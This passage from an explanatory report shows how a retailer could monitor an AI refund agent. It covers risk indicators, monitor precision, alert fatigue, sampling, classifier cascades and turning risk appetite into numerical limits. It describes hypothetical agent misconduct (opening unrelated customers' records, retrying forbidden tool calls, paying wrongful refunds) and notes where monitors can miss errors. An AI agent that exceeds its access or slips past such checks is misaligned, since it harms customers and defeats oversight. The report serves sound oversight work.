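An indicator scores 0 for evidence if only a plausible mechanism links it to the harm, and 2 if it measures the harm directly. It scores 0 for lead time if it moves after the loss, 1 if it moves at about the same time and 2 if it moves before. It scores 2 for cost if it is cheap.

| Candidate | Evidence | Lead time | Cost | Manipulation | Total | Changes a decision? | Result |
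|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups that don't match the customer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Yes | Keep |
| Changes since the last evaluation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Yes | Keep |
| Planted refunds that reviewers refuse | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Keep |
| Unused permissions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Only once | Fix instead |
| Refunds that rely on an unconfirmed promise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Keep |
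| Refunds of $450–500 for items over $500 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Keep |
| False claims of a promised refund | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Duplicate |
| Share of consequential calls | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | No | Drop |
| Harmful-error rate in a random audit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Keep |
| Approval rate for refunds above $500 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Duplicate |
| Cases with more than five messages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | No | Drop |
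| Refused tool calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes | Duplicate |

The share of consequential calls fails because paying refunds and sending emails is the agent's job, so nobody at the retailer would act differently if the share rose from 33% to 36%. The number of unused permissions scores well, but an engineer should remove the 14 idle ones. After that the number will hardly change, so the retailer can check it whenever somebody changes the agent's access.

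A count of refused calls repeats part of the count of mismatched lookups and misses the mismatched lookups that succeeded. Planted test refunds measure reviewers' attention better than the approval rate does. Counting false claims would add little to a count of the refunds that the agent paid because of them.

The audit shows why the last step is necessary. It takes the most time, about 67 hours a month for 400 cases of ten minutes each, and it is a lagging indicator, so a ranking by total score would leave it out of the top six. But it is the only candidate that can find kinds of wrongful refunds that nobody anticipated. For unnecessary access, mismatched lookups measure the harm and untested changes give an earlier warning.

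The table leaves out two general indicators: the share of agents that are monitored and the time it takes to detect and stop a fault. Both depend on staff and systems that serve all eight agents, so the retailer can report a single company-wide figure for each.

The scores are judgements, and a difference of one point means little. Two people could score the candidates separately and discuss only the large disagreements. The Institute also advises starting with a small set of indicators and collecting the data by hand. It says many organisations instead built costly automatic links to their core systems because they wrongly assumed their indicators would never change.

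### What the board should see

A team that runs an agent needs enough detail to find faults. According to the Institute, executives and boards have limited time and should normally see only the metrics that matter most for the largest current risks. The five companies that Chou and colleagues interviewed all report to a risk committee every quarter, but only some of their boards receive the updates. The companies' risk managers had found that discussing the numbers behind each threshold drew executives into too much detail, so the managers emphasised trends. The interviews do not show that these practices reduce losses.

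The retailer's refund team could watch all six indicators. The board could receive two figures each quarter, covering all eight agents: the money lost through wrongful actions and the number of customers whose records an agent opened unnecessarily. The board has little use for the number of untested changes, because it doesn't decide whether to rerun a test. A single serious disclosure would barely affect a quarterly trend, so the board should hear about it separately.

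### Nine harmful cases among 509 flags

Suppose that the agent opens another customer's record without need in 10 of the month's 50,000 cases. The retailer has a second model read every trace and flag suspicious ones. This monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of cases it flags is

10 × 0.9 + 49,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 500 = 509

Only 9 of the 509 flagged items are harmful, so precision is 1.8%, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 85 hours, or about half of one employee's working month.

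The precision is low because the harm is rare. If the same monitor looked for the month's 500 wrongful refunds, it would flag 945 cases, 450 of them correctly, for a precision of 48%. In general,

precision = (detection rate × share harmful) / (detection rate × share harmful + false-positive rate × share harmless)

When almost every case is harmless, the second term in the denominator dominates. Catching more of the harmful cases therefore hardly improves precision, but reducing false positives improves it a lot:

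| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cases flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 85 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 510 | 10 | 2.0% | 85 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 59 | 9 | 15% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 14 | 9 | 64% | 2 hours |

Real alerts can be much less precise than this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, cites measurements from one large operation where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

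#### False alarms across many indicators

Adding indicators causes a similar problem even if each is fairly reliable. If each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, and the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *n* of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Indicators | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
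| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |

With six indicators, the refund team would see a false alarm in about one week in four. But anyone responsible for all eight agents would have 48 indicators to monitor, and would see at least one false alarm in 91% of weeks.

Indicators are rarely independent. A sale, for example, may raise several at once. False alarms then come in clusters, with more weeks without any in between, but the average number stays the same. The retailer could also set more extreme thresholds, but warnings would then come later.

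### Do people stop responding?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts after receiving too many. Much of the measured evidence comes from medicine, because clinical software records both the warning and the response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained almost 1.3 million reminders, such as a note that a vaccination was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

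Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit (95% interval 18% to 40%). It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians with more patient visits were no less likely to accept reminders. The researchers also followed six new reminders from launch and found no steady decline in acceptance.

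These results suggest that the number of alerts at one moment and their repetition matter more than a long working day or months of exposure. But nobody assigned the number of reminders at random, so clinicians who received more may have differed in other ways, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. These results also conflict with earlier research. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

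Override rates alone are hard to interpret. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians at two academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Many of those overrides may have been correct. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss true alerts as well.

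*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four useful ones. The centre redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians then accepted more of them. If all four useful alerts survived the redesign, they would make up a third of the remaining 12. Acceptance could therefore have improved because a larger share of the alerts were useful, even if clinicians read them no more closely than before.

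Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. But burnout can have many causes, and the figure doesn't measure how many cyberattacks went unnoticed.

A more useful study, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026), tests whether putting alerts in a better order would help. In one company's network, six rules of a single security tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week. To rank the alerts, the researchers combined each alert's severity with four patterns, such as whether several different rules had fired on the same machine and whether that type of alert was rare. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert would rank above a randomly chosen false one.

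Across eight datasets, that chance averaged 92% for the combined score, 87% for the best single component and 72% for severity alone. Random order would give 50%. Most of the data came from test networks, and the experiment measured the ranking rather than analysts' attention. Still, the results show that a team with time for only 50 alerts could use the combined score to choose better ones.

The retailer can act on the medical findings without settling what causes fatigue. If the agent retries a forbidden call 200 times in one case, the reviewer should get one alert with a count of 200. The reviewer should also get only one alert when two indicators flag the same refund.

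### Monitoring by risk tier

The retailer doesn't have to monitor all eight agents equally. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor, and that the risk of each deployment should do so instead. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. The retailer might use three tiers:

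| Tier | Example | Automatic checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Refund agent | Scope and refund rules in every case | 400 random cases a month, plus alerts |
| Medium | Agent that drafts product descriptions | Scope in every case | 50 random cases a month, plus alerts |
| Low | Agent that summarises meetings | Scope in every case | 20 random cases a quarter, plus alerts |

A tier should reflect what an agent can do, which may be far more than its job requires. If the meeting agent's login also opens the customer database, the agent belongs in the high tier until an engineer restricts the login. The retailer should reconsider the tier whenever somebody adds a tool or a permission. Checking scope automatically in every tier takes little effort, and without it an agent wrongly placed in the low tier could go unobserved for months.

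### Random samples miss rare harm

Random sampling works well for wrongful refunds. Four errors in a sample of 400 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.5% for the error rate. This is precise enough for the retailer to notice a rise to 5%, and the retailer needs to read less than 1% of its cases.

The same sample has only about an 8% chance of containing any of the ten cases of unnecessary access. Finding rare harm requires sampling from a group in which it is more common. Suppose that comparing customer numbers picks out 250 cases with a mismatched lookup: the ten harmful cases and 240 legitimate gift returns. A random 100 of these would contain four harmful cases on average. The retailer should leave those 100 cases out of its harmful-error rate because they would inflate it.

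### A cheap check before a costly one

The retailer could also have the monitoring model read only those 250 cases. With the same accuracy as before, it would flag about 11 cases, nine of them harmful, and the review would take two hours instead of 85. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a gift return looks more like unnecessary access than an ordinary case does. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the gift returns, there would be 33 flags and the review would take five and a half hours, still far less than 85.

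Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to image-recognition software from 2001, which rejected most candidates in a first step that took little computation and ran heavier computation only on the ambiguous rest.

Anthropic's misuse filters are a well-documented recent example, though they screen conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, rather than for agents leaving their scope. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new one adds about 1% and refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries. Srikumar and Nguyen attribute the saving to running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on what that check flags.

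The technical paper behind the announcement gives a more complicated explanation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the system in several steps:

| Step | Effect on computing cost |
|---|---|
| One classifier reads each reply together with its prompt | About 50% more than the first version |
| A small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% to a larger one; newer models and other optimisations | 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier |
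| A probe that reads the model's internal activations does the first screening | More than 40 times cheaper than the single classifier |

In the second step, a newer version of the larger classifier cut compute by a factor of three on its own, and everything else, including the cascade, contributed a further factor of about 1.8. The small classifier needed about a third as much compute as the large one to read the same traffic, but it had to read all the traffic, so it used 77% of the cascade's compute. The largest saving came from the probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made.

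A company that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see the model's internal activations, so it shouldn't expect a reduction from 23% to 1%. But the retailer's first check, comparing two customer numbers, takes just as little computing and sends only 250 of 50,000 cases (0.5%) to the next step. Cascades save the most when the first step is a simple rule like this.

The weakness of this design, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, is that the second check covers only the cases that the first one flags. If the refund agent confuses two similar accounts, for example, the comparison of customer numbers can miss the error, and the monitoring model then never reviews the case. The retailer can look for such gaps by also sending the model a few hundred randomly chosen cases that the comparison didn't flag.

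Cunningham and colleagues found no clear loss of protection from their cascade. Testers trying to defeat it discovered five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. The rates are almost identical, but with so few vulnerabilities, a substantial difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Storing more than anyone reads

Monitoring less can leave a company without evidence when something goes wrong. OpenAI could date the early signs of the Hugging Face breach only because it still had the records. Srikumar and Nguyen nevertheless advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call, because the cost of storing and processing the data would be impractical for a bank.

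The objection is a good argument for keeping records, but a record doesn't have to generate an alert. The retailer can set the amount separately at each stage:

| Stage | Refund agent, per month |
|---|---|
| Store | All 300,000 tool calls, with the customer number, result, model version and prompt version |
| Check automatically | All 50,000 cases |
| Alert somebody | A few dozen cases |
| Read without an alert | 400 random cases |

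If each call and its result take up 10 kilobytes, a month of calls takes up 3 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The bank's harder problem is that its data are spread across several companies that don't share them. If it has to keep less data, it should give up the model's reasoning text before the record of what the agent did.

Sampling the log itself would be a mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers may record only one data packet in 1,000. This is enough to measure traffic, but a log of one in 1,000 of the refund agent's cases would have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones. A complete log also lets the retailer apply a new indicator to last year's cases.

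Full storage creates a privacy risk, because traces contain names, addresses and purchases that a thief could steal. The retailer can reduce this risk by storing the ID number of each record the agent opened instead of its contents, limiting who can read the traces, and deleting them after a fixed period. The Institute makes a similar distinction for reports. It says they should normally cover only exceptions, but managers and auditors should be able to see data on every indicator if they ask.

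### What a single score can hide

Another way to reduce the number of indicators is to combine them into a composite score. The Institute thinks composites may eventually predict losses better than single metrics do, but it says building one requires understanding what causes the exposure and analyzing statistically how the metrics relate. With 15 incidents in 400 agent-weeks, the retailer has far too little data to estimate weights for six indicators. Scores designed for AI agents therefore tend to use weights that somebody has chosen.

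*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an agent proposes. A language model, with some human help, rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. AURA then converts the weighted average of these ratings to a score out of 100. In one example set of bands, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and passes those above 60 to a person.

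Take an action that scores 0.1 on four dimensions and 1.0, the worst possible value, on privacy. With equal weights, its score is

100 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0) / 5 = 28

The system would approve the action automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this by adding a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which would be 72 out of 100 here. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the spread is high. But the sample bands use only the average, so a company that copied only those bands would still approve the action. *AURA* demonstrates the method only on a sample case, a web agent that fills in sign-up forms, which can't show whether higher scores go with more harm.

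Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for a whole agent, which determines how thoroughly a bank tests and monitors it:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool term adds a weight for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action, with the total capped at 20. The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 go into the top tier, and those scoring below 15.2 go into the lowest.

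The refund agent has three tools that read internal data, one that reads the courier's system and two with irreversible effects, so its tool term is 12.5. If the retailer rates the agent's impact at 6 and its autonomy at 4, the score is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 19.4, which puts it in the middle tier. The tool that can open all two million customer records contributes 0.2 of those 19.4 points.

An agent that only looks up customer records for staff would score even lower. Reading information without further action has an impact of 1, so even with full autonomy the agent would score 3.2 and receive the lightest monitoring. The retailer would have to rate its impact at 5 to move it up a tier. The cap on the tool term is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from pushing an agent into a high tier, which is sensible. But Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate it with an agent that has 60 read-only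 tools and indexes a company's logs and documents. That agent lands in the lowest tier, although a leak from it could be serious. They tested the formula on 17 simulated agents, which shows that it works as they intended but not that agents in the top tier cause more harm.

Composite scores are better suited to ranking. In the security alerts that Uetz and colleagues studied, a combined score outperformed each of its components, and a ranking mistake there only means that an analyst reads an alert later than ideal. The retailer could also use a composite score to sort flagged cases or make a first guess at an agent's tier.

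The decision to keep the agent running shouldn't depend on a composite indicator, because a fall in wrongful refunds could offset a rise in unnecessary access. Setting the composite to its worst component's value would prevent this, but with 20 components, one will often be high by chance. For the refund agent, six indicators are few enough to read separately.

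## Turning risk appetite into numerical limits

The refund team now has six indicators, but nobody has set an upper limit for any of them. The retailer's board has said only that it accepts small refund errors in exchange for quick service. One manager could take that to permit 100 wrongful refunds a month, and another 1,000.

### From "acceptable" to 0.4%

The board first has to choose a tolerance in dollars per month. No formula can make this choice, but a comparison helps. Suppose the agent saves $200,000 a month in wages and the board will give up a tenth of that to refund errors. The tolerance is then $20,000 a month. If the average wrongful refund costs the retailer $100, the rest is arithmetic:

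$20,000 / $100 = 200 wrongful refunds a month

200 / 50,000 cases = 0.4%

The limit for the harmful-error rate is therefore 0.4%, which the agent already exceeds. The retailer's random audits found 40 wrongful refunds in 4,000 cases, a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. At that rate, the agent loses about $50,000 a month. When the risk appetite was stated only in words, the board could believe that the agent complied with it. The retailer has to reduce the error rate, limit the agent to 20,000 cases a month at the present error rate, or ask the board to accept a loss of about $50,000 a month.

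The limit also depends on two quantities that change, the average loss and the number of cases:

| Situation | Wrongful refunds allowed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 200 | 0.4% |
| Average loss rises to $150 | 133 | 0.27% |
| A sale brings 80,000 cases | 200 | 0.25% |
| Both | 133 | 0.17% |

If the team keeps the limit at 0.4% through the sale, it could lose $32,000 at the usual $100 per error without exceeding the limit. The retailer should recalculate the limit when volume or the cost per error changes, or track the estimated dollar loss alongside the error rate.

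The board should also say whether $20,000 is an average or a maximum. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.4% would lose more than $20,000 in about half of all months, because the number and size of errors vary by chance. Suppose the losses from single errors have a standard deviation of $100, the same as their average. With *m* independent errors expected in a month, the total loss has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × *m*) dollars. To stay within the tolerance in 95% of months, the retailer needs

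100*m* + 1.64 × √(20,000*m*) ≤ 20,000

The largest *m* that satisfies this is about 170, which lowers the limit from 0.4% to 0.34%. The number of errors varies more than this when errors share a cause, so even 0.34% may be too high.

### The loss before anybody stops the agent

A limit on the monthly error rate gives little protection against a sudden fault. Suppose a bad edit to the prompt makes the agent pay $500 in every case, whatever the customer is owed, and an engineer stops it after two hours, when it has handled about 139 cases. If the agent makes no other mistakes that month, its error rate is 0.28%, well below the limit, but the retailer has lost about $69,000.

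The retailer therefore needs a second limit, on the loss that one fault can cause before somebody stops the agent. The most it can lose is

cases per hour × loss per case × hours until the agent stops

If detection takes four hours and the agent then stops immediately, the loss is 69 refunds an hour × $500 × 4 hours = $138,000, or almost seven times the monthly tolerance. If payments already in the queue continue for another 40 minutes, the loss rises by about $23,000. This is a worst case, since few faults would affect every refund and push each one to the cap.

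Suppose the board will accept a loss of at most $10,000 from any single fault. At $500 a case, that is 20 refunds, which the agent can pay in about 17 minutes. If the retailer can't detect a fault that quickly, it could have the payment system cap the agent's total refunds in any 60 minutes. The highest cap that keeps the loss within the maximum is

hourly cap = $10,000 / hours until the agent stops

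| Time until the agent stops | Highest hourly cap | Does it leave room for ordinary refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $2,500 | No |
| 2 hours | $5,000 | No |
| 1 hour | $10,000 | Yes, on an ordinary day |
| 17 minutes | None needed | Yes |

If the average refund is $100, ordinary refunds come to about $6,900 an hour, so a cap of $2,500 would make most customers wait for their money. An hourly cap high enough for ordinary refunds would meet the board's maximum only if somebody stopped the agent within about an hour and a half, or sooner on busy days. If the retailer instead lowered the $500 limit on each refund, four hours to detection would require a limit of $36, and a person would have to approve the refund for the $120 coffee machine.

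Delaying refunds might be cheaper. If the payment system holds each refund for four hours and staff can cancel the queue, the retailer loses no money from a fault found within those four hours. It would also have to delay the confirmation emails, or it would promise refunds that it then cancels. Customers would probably accept the delay, since card refunds often take days anyway.

Spending caps don't help with a narrow fault. If the agent misjudges every partly delivered order, it makes about 1,000 wrong decisions a month. At $100 each, these errors cost only $139 an hour, far too little to trigger a cap, but they add up to about $70,000 if nobody notices for three weeks. The audited error rate can reveal this fault, since three weeks of these errors alone would put the month's rate at 1.4%. The retailer still needs the cap, which is better than the error rate at containing fast losses.

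If the board's $20,000 covers all eight agents, the retailer also has to divide it among them. An even split would leave the refund agent $2,500 and a limit of 0.05%, but that makes little sense if most of the others can't make payments. The maximum loss from one fault is harder to divide. Agents that use the same language model may fail together after an update, so the retailer should add up the losses they could all cause in the same four hours.

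### When the board accepts no events

The board is stricter about customer records and accepts no misuse. To turn this into a limit, the retailer has to exclude legitimate lookups, such as those for gift returns.

"None" can mean that no event is acceptable, in which case the retailer will treat every confirmed event as a breach. If it means that the probability of an event is zero, it is false for any agent that can open the wrong record. A board that wants a probability of zero has to remove the agent's access to records, and then the agent can't check who is asking for a refund.

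The retailer's current agent unnecessarily opens an unrelated person's record in about ten cases a month. If the limit were zero events and every breach stopped the agent, it would stop about every three days, and staff would soon look for reasons not to count an event. The retailer should restrict the agent's login to the records each case requires before applying a limit of zero.

The retailer still needs a number for the remaining risk. It could aim for no more than one event a year, or 1 in 600,000 cases. It should also limit how many records one fault could expose, using the same calculation as for money. The agent makes about 417 tool calls an hour, so if a fault turned every call into a record lookup, the agent could open almost 1,700 records in four hours. If the database allowed only two customers' records per case, which is enough for a gift return, the fault could expose about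 280 strangers' records, which would still be a serious breach.

### What clean audits can support

Suppose auditors check a random sample and find no events. The true rate may still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how far above. If each case has a probability *p* of containing an event and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*,

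(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At ten minutes per audit, it gives the retailer the following:

| Audits without an event | Upper bound on the rate | Events per month at that rate | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 375 | 67 hours |
| 750 | 0.4% | 200 | 125 hours |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 2,500 hours |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 25,000 hours |

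The monthly audit of 400 cases is too small to show that the agent is within its 0.4% limit for wrongful refunds, even if it finds none. Two months of audits with no wrongful refunds would be enough, provided that nobody has changed the agent in between.

Requiring zero errors would often fail a good agent, though. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 750 audits without an error. The retailer can allow for some errors by auditing more cases. One error in about 1,200 cases supports the same 0.4% bound, as do three errors in just over 1,900.

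Random audits won't work for customer records. One employee would need about 15 months to audit 15,000 cases, and even if every case were clean, the agent could still be causing ten events a month, the rate the board finds unacceptable. Supporting a claim of at most one event a year would take 1.8 million clean audits, or three years of the agent's entire caseload.

The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every event they see. If they catch only 60%, the upper bound after 750 clean audits is 3/(0.6 × 750), or about 0.67%. The sample has to resemble the cases the retailer cares about, so a clean sample from a quiet month supports no conclusion about the sales season.

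The automatic comparison of customer numbers can give a tighter upper bound with less work, because it runs on all 50,000 cases. If it catches 90% of needless lookups and finds none in a month, the upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 15,000 cases. The retailer would have to verify the 90% by planting test cases, because a check that has stopped working also finds nothing.

Tests on difficult cases are another efficient source of evidence. Suppose needless lookups happen only when a customer mistypes the order number, and 1% of customers do so. If the agent handles 750 such cases correctly on a copy of the retailer's systems, the upper bound on the rate of needless lookups in those cases is 0.4%. Across all cases, it is 0.4% of 1%, or 1 in 25,000. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else causes needless lookups, so the automatic comparison should still cover every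 case.

### What regulators and official guidance ask for

Official guidance is unlikely to give a company a ready-made figure. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. MAS expects boards and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite. If an institution can't bring the risks of a supplier's AI within that appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

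Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the requirements for oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those for controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the rules, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

Press accounts of the final guidelines mention no numerical limits. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says MAS wants institutions to judge each use by factors such as the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy of the system. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with summaries of internal meetings, while credit decisions need stricter controls. A bank can use these factors to decide which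 agents need limits first, but it still has to set the limits itself.

In its response to the MAS consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms and their advisers, asked MAS to clarify when a business process is "materially dependent" on AI. It also cautioned against definitions or thresholds that would stop firms from judging this for their own circumstances. Regulated firms have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but the argument is sound for error rates. A limit of 0.4% suits an agent that handles 50,000 cases and loses $100 per error, but it would be far too loose for one that approves mortgages and needlessly strict for one that summarises meetings.

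MAS also worked with the MindForge consortium, a group of financial and technology firms, on a practical handbook. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists the 17 considerations in the edition for executives. One is to build AI risks into the firm's existing risk framework and appetite, and others concern metrics, monitoring and contingency plans. The summary contains no numerical limits. A more detailed handbook followed in March 2026, and its case studies from individual institutions are more likely to contain worked figures.

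The standards of APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, come closest to setting out the steps from risk appetite to limit, although they aren't specific to AI. According to *From Model Risk to Agent Risk*, a blog post about managing agents, CPS 220 requires a risk appetite statement approved by the board, and CPS 230 and its practice guide add indicators, limits and tolerance levels to support that appetite. The post argues that supervisors in several countries let institutions choose their own thresholds and then ask them to explain why those thresholds are reasonable. A bank can answer by showing how it got from $20,000 to 0.4%, which it can't do if it copied 0.4% from a competitor.

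Guidance is less consistent on how much of this the board should do itself. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for risk appetite and tolerance levels. ASIFMA wants boards to set the strategy and risk appetite framework, and to leave detailed implementation to committees and managers. At the retailer, the board could choose the $20,000 a month, the $10,000 for a single fault and the rule on customer records. Managers would calculate the limits from these, because the error rate that corresponds to $20,000 changes with every sale.

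### How AI developers define their limits

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have published safety frameworks, which set out their own rules for keeping risk acceptable. These frameworks concern catastrophes, such as AI helping to build biological weapons, so their contents are of little use to a retailer. They are still useful for checking whether organisations that promise to stay within a limit state what it is.

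AI developers mostly don't turn their risk appetite into numerical limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, where 25% means that a framework addresses a point only partially, with few details. The frameworks often described thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition.

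Developers also scored poorly in the wider category of risk analysis, which covers tolerances, KRIs and their thresholds, with a median of 17%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in this category would reach only 39%, the lowest such figure of the study's four categories. The equivalent figure for governance, which includes audits and the board's role, is 75%. Developers can copy the way banks set up audit committees, but they have fewer precedents for measuring the risk of a new kind of model.

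Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks, so their scores miss any stricter internal limits and don't show whether developers follow the limits they publish. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a developer could score well with a threshold that is far too high. One of the researchers was also the lead author of the proposal on which the criteria are based. Some of the frameworks have changed since then, including Anthropic's, which it replaced in February 2026.

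The study offers two reasons for stating a tolerance openly, and both apply to the retailer. A company that doesn't state one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. For example, the developer xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeds the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking skill. Nobody could have noticed this if the draft had said only that xAI would avoid "severe" risks.

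Some developers also define acceptable risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry over time. The retailer would run a similar risk if it set each quarter's limit at the previous quarter's average, because a slow rise in errors would also raise the limit.

#### Pairing a risk limit with a control limit

Stelling and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in pairs. If a KRI reaches a certain value, a KCI must reach a corresponding value, so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. The retailer can calculate such a pair for human approval. Suppose people check every refund before the agent pays it. The share of wrongful refunds they must catch is

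1 − (limit / error rate before the check) = 1 − (0.4% / 1%) = 60%

If the agent's error rate rises to 2%, reviewers must catch 80%. The retailer can measure the share they actually catch with planted refunds.

This calculation helps check plans that rely on human approval. The best group of reviewers in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of excessive actions, just short of what the retailer needs. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test, the retailer's error rate would fall only from 1% to about 0.86%, still more than twice the limit. Reviewing 50,000 cases a month at 30 seconds each would also take about 417 hours, so the retailer may prefer to send reviewers only the riskiest refunds and calculate the pair for those.

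### Is 0.4% falsely precise?

The main objection to numerical limits is that they look more scientific than they are. The board's $20,000 is a judgement, and the average loss of $100 is an estimate. If that estimate comes from the 40 wrongful refunds that auditors found, its 95% interval is about $70 to $130. The limit could then be from about 0.3% to 0.6%, even if the number of cases is certain. A manager who sees 0.39% against a limit of 0.40% may therefore feel safe without good reason.

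Much of this is right, but it is a reason to show the uncertainty. The board decides the tolerance, so it can't be imprecise in the way an estimate can. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful even though nobody believes that 51 is dangerous and 49 is safe. Calculating the limit from the tolerance does involve estimates, so the retailer should round the result, and it could use 0.3% to be cautious. Stelling and colleagues similarly recommend a safety margin in thresholds, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. An alert threshold short of the limit also provides some margin.

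If an enterprise stated its risk appetite only in words, somebody would still have to decide whether 500 wrongful refunds a month are acceptable, probably during an incident and under pressure to keep the agent running. The figures behind that decision would be as rough as those behind a numerical limit, and nobody would have examined them beforehand.

The objection is stronger for harm to customers' privacy. The retailer could assign a cost of $200 to each record that the agent opens without need, and add it to the refund losses. The total would be falsely precise because the $200 would have no basis in what the customers lost. It would also let managers trade privacy against wages, which the board has ruled out. The retailer can avoid both problems by counting events and capping the number of records at risk, since neither requires a price.

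People may also treat any rate below the limit as acceptable. At 0.39%, the agent still makes 195 wrongful refunds a month, and a team with no other goal has little reason to reduce them. The retailer can give the team a lower target as a KPI and use the limit to decide whether the agent may keep running without restrictions.

The retailer should keep a dated record of each limit with the tolerance, the average loss, the number of cases and the assumed detection time behind it. If somebody later raises the limit from 0.4% to 0.6% for the same number of cases, the reason may be that the average wrongful refund now costs $67, in which case the board's tolerance hasn't changed. Or the retailer may have decided to accept a loss of $30,000 a month, which only the board should be able to do.

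## Setting alert thresholds and deciding what a breach triggers

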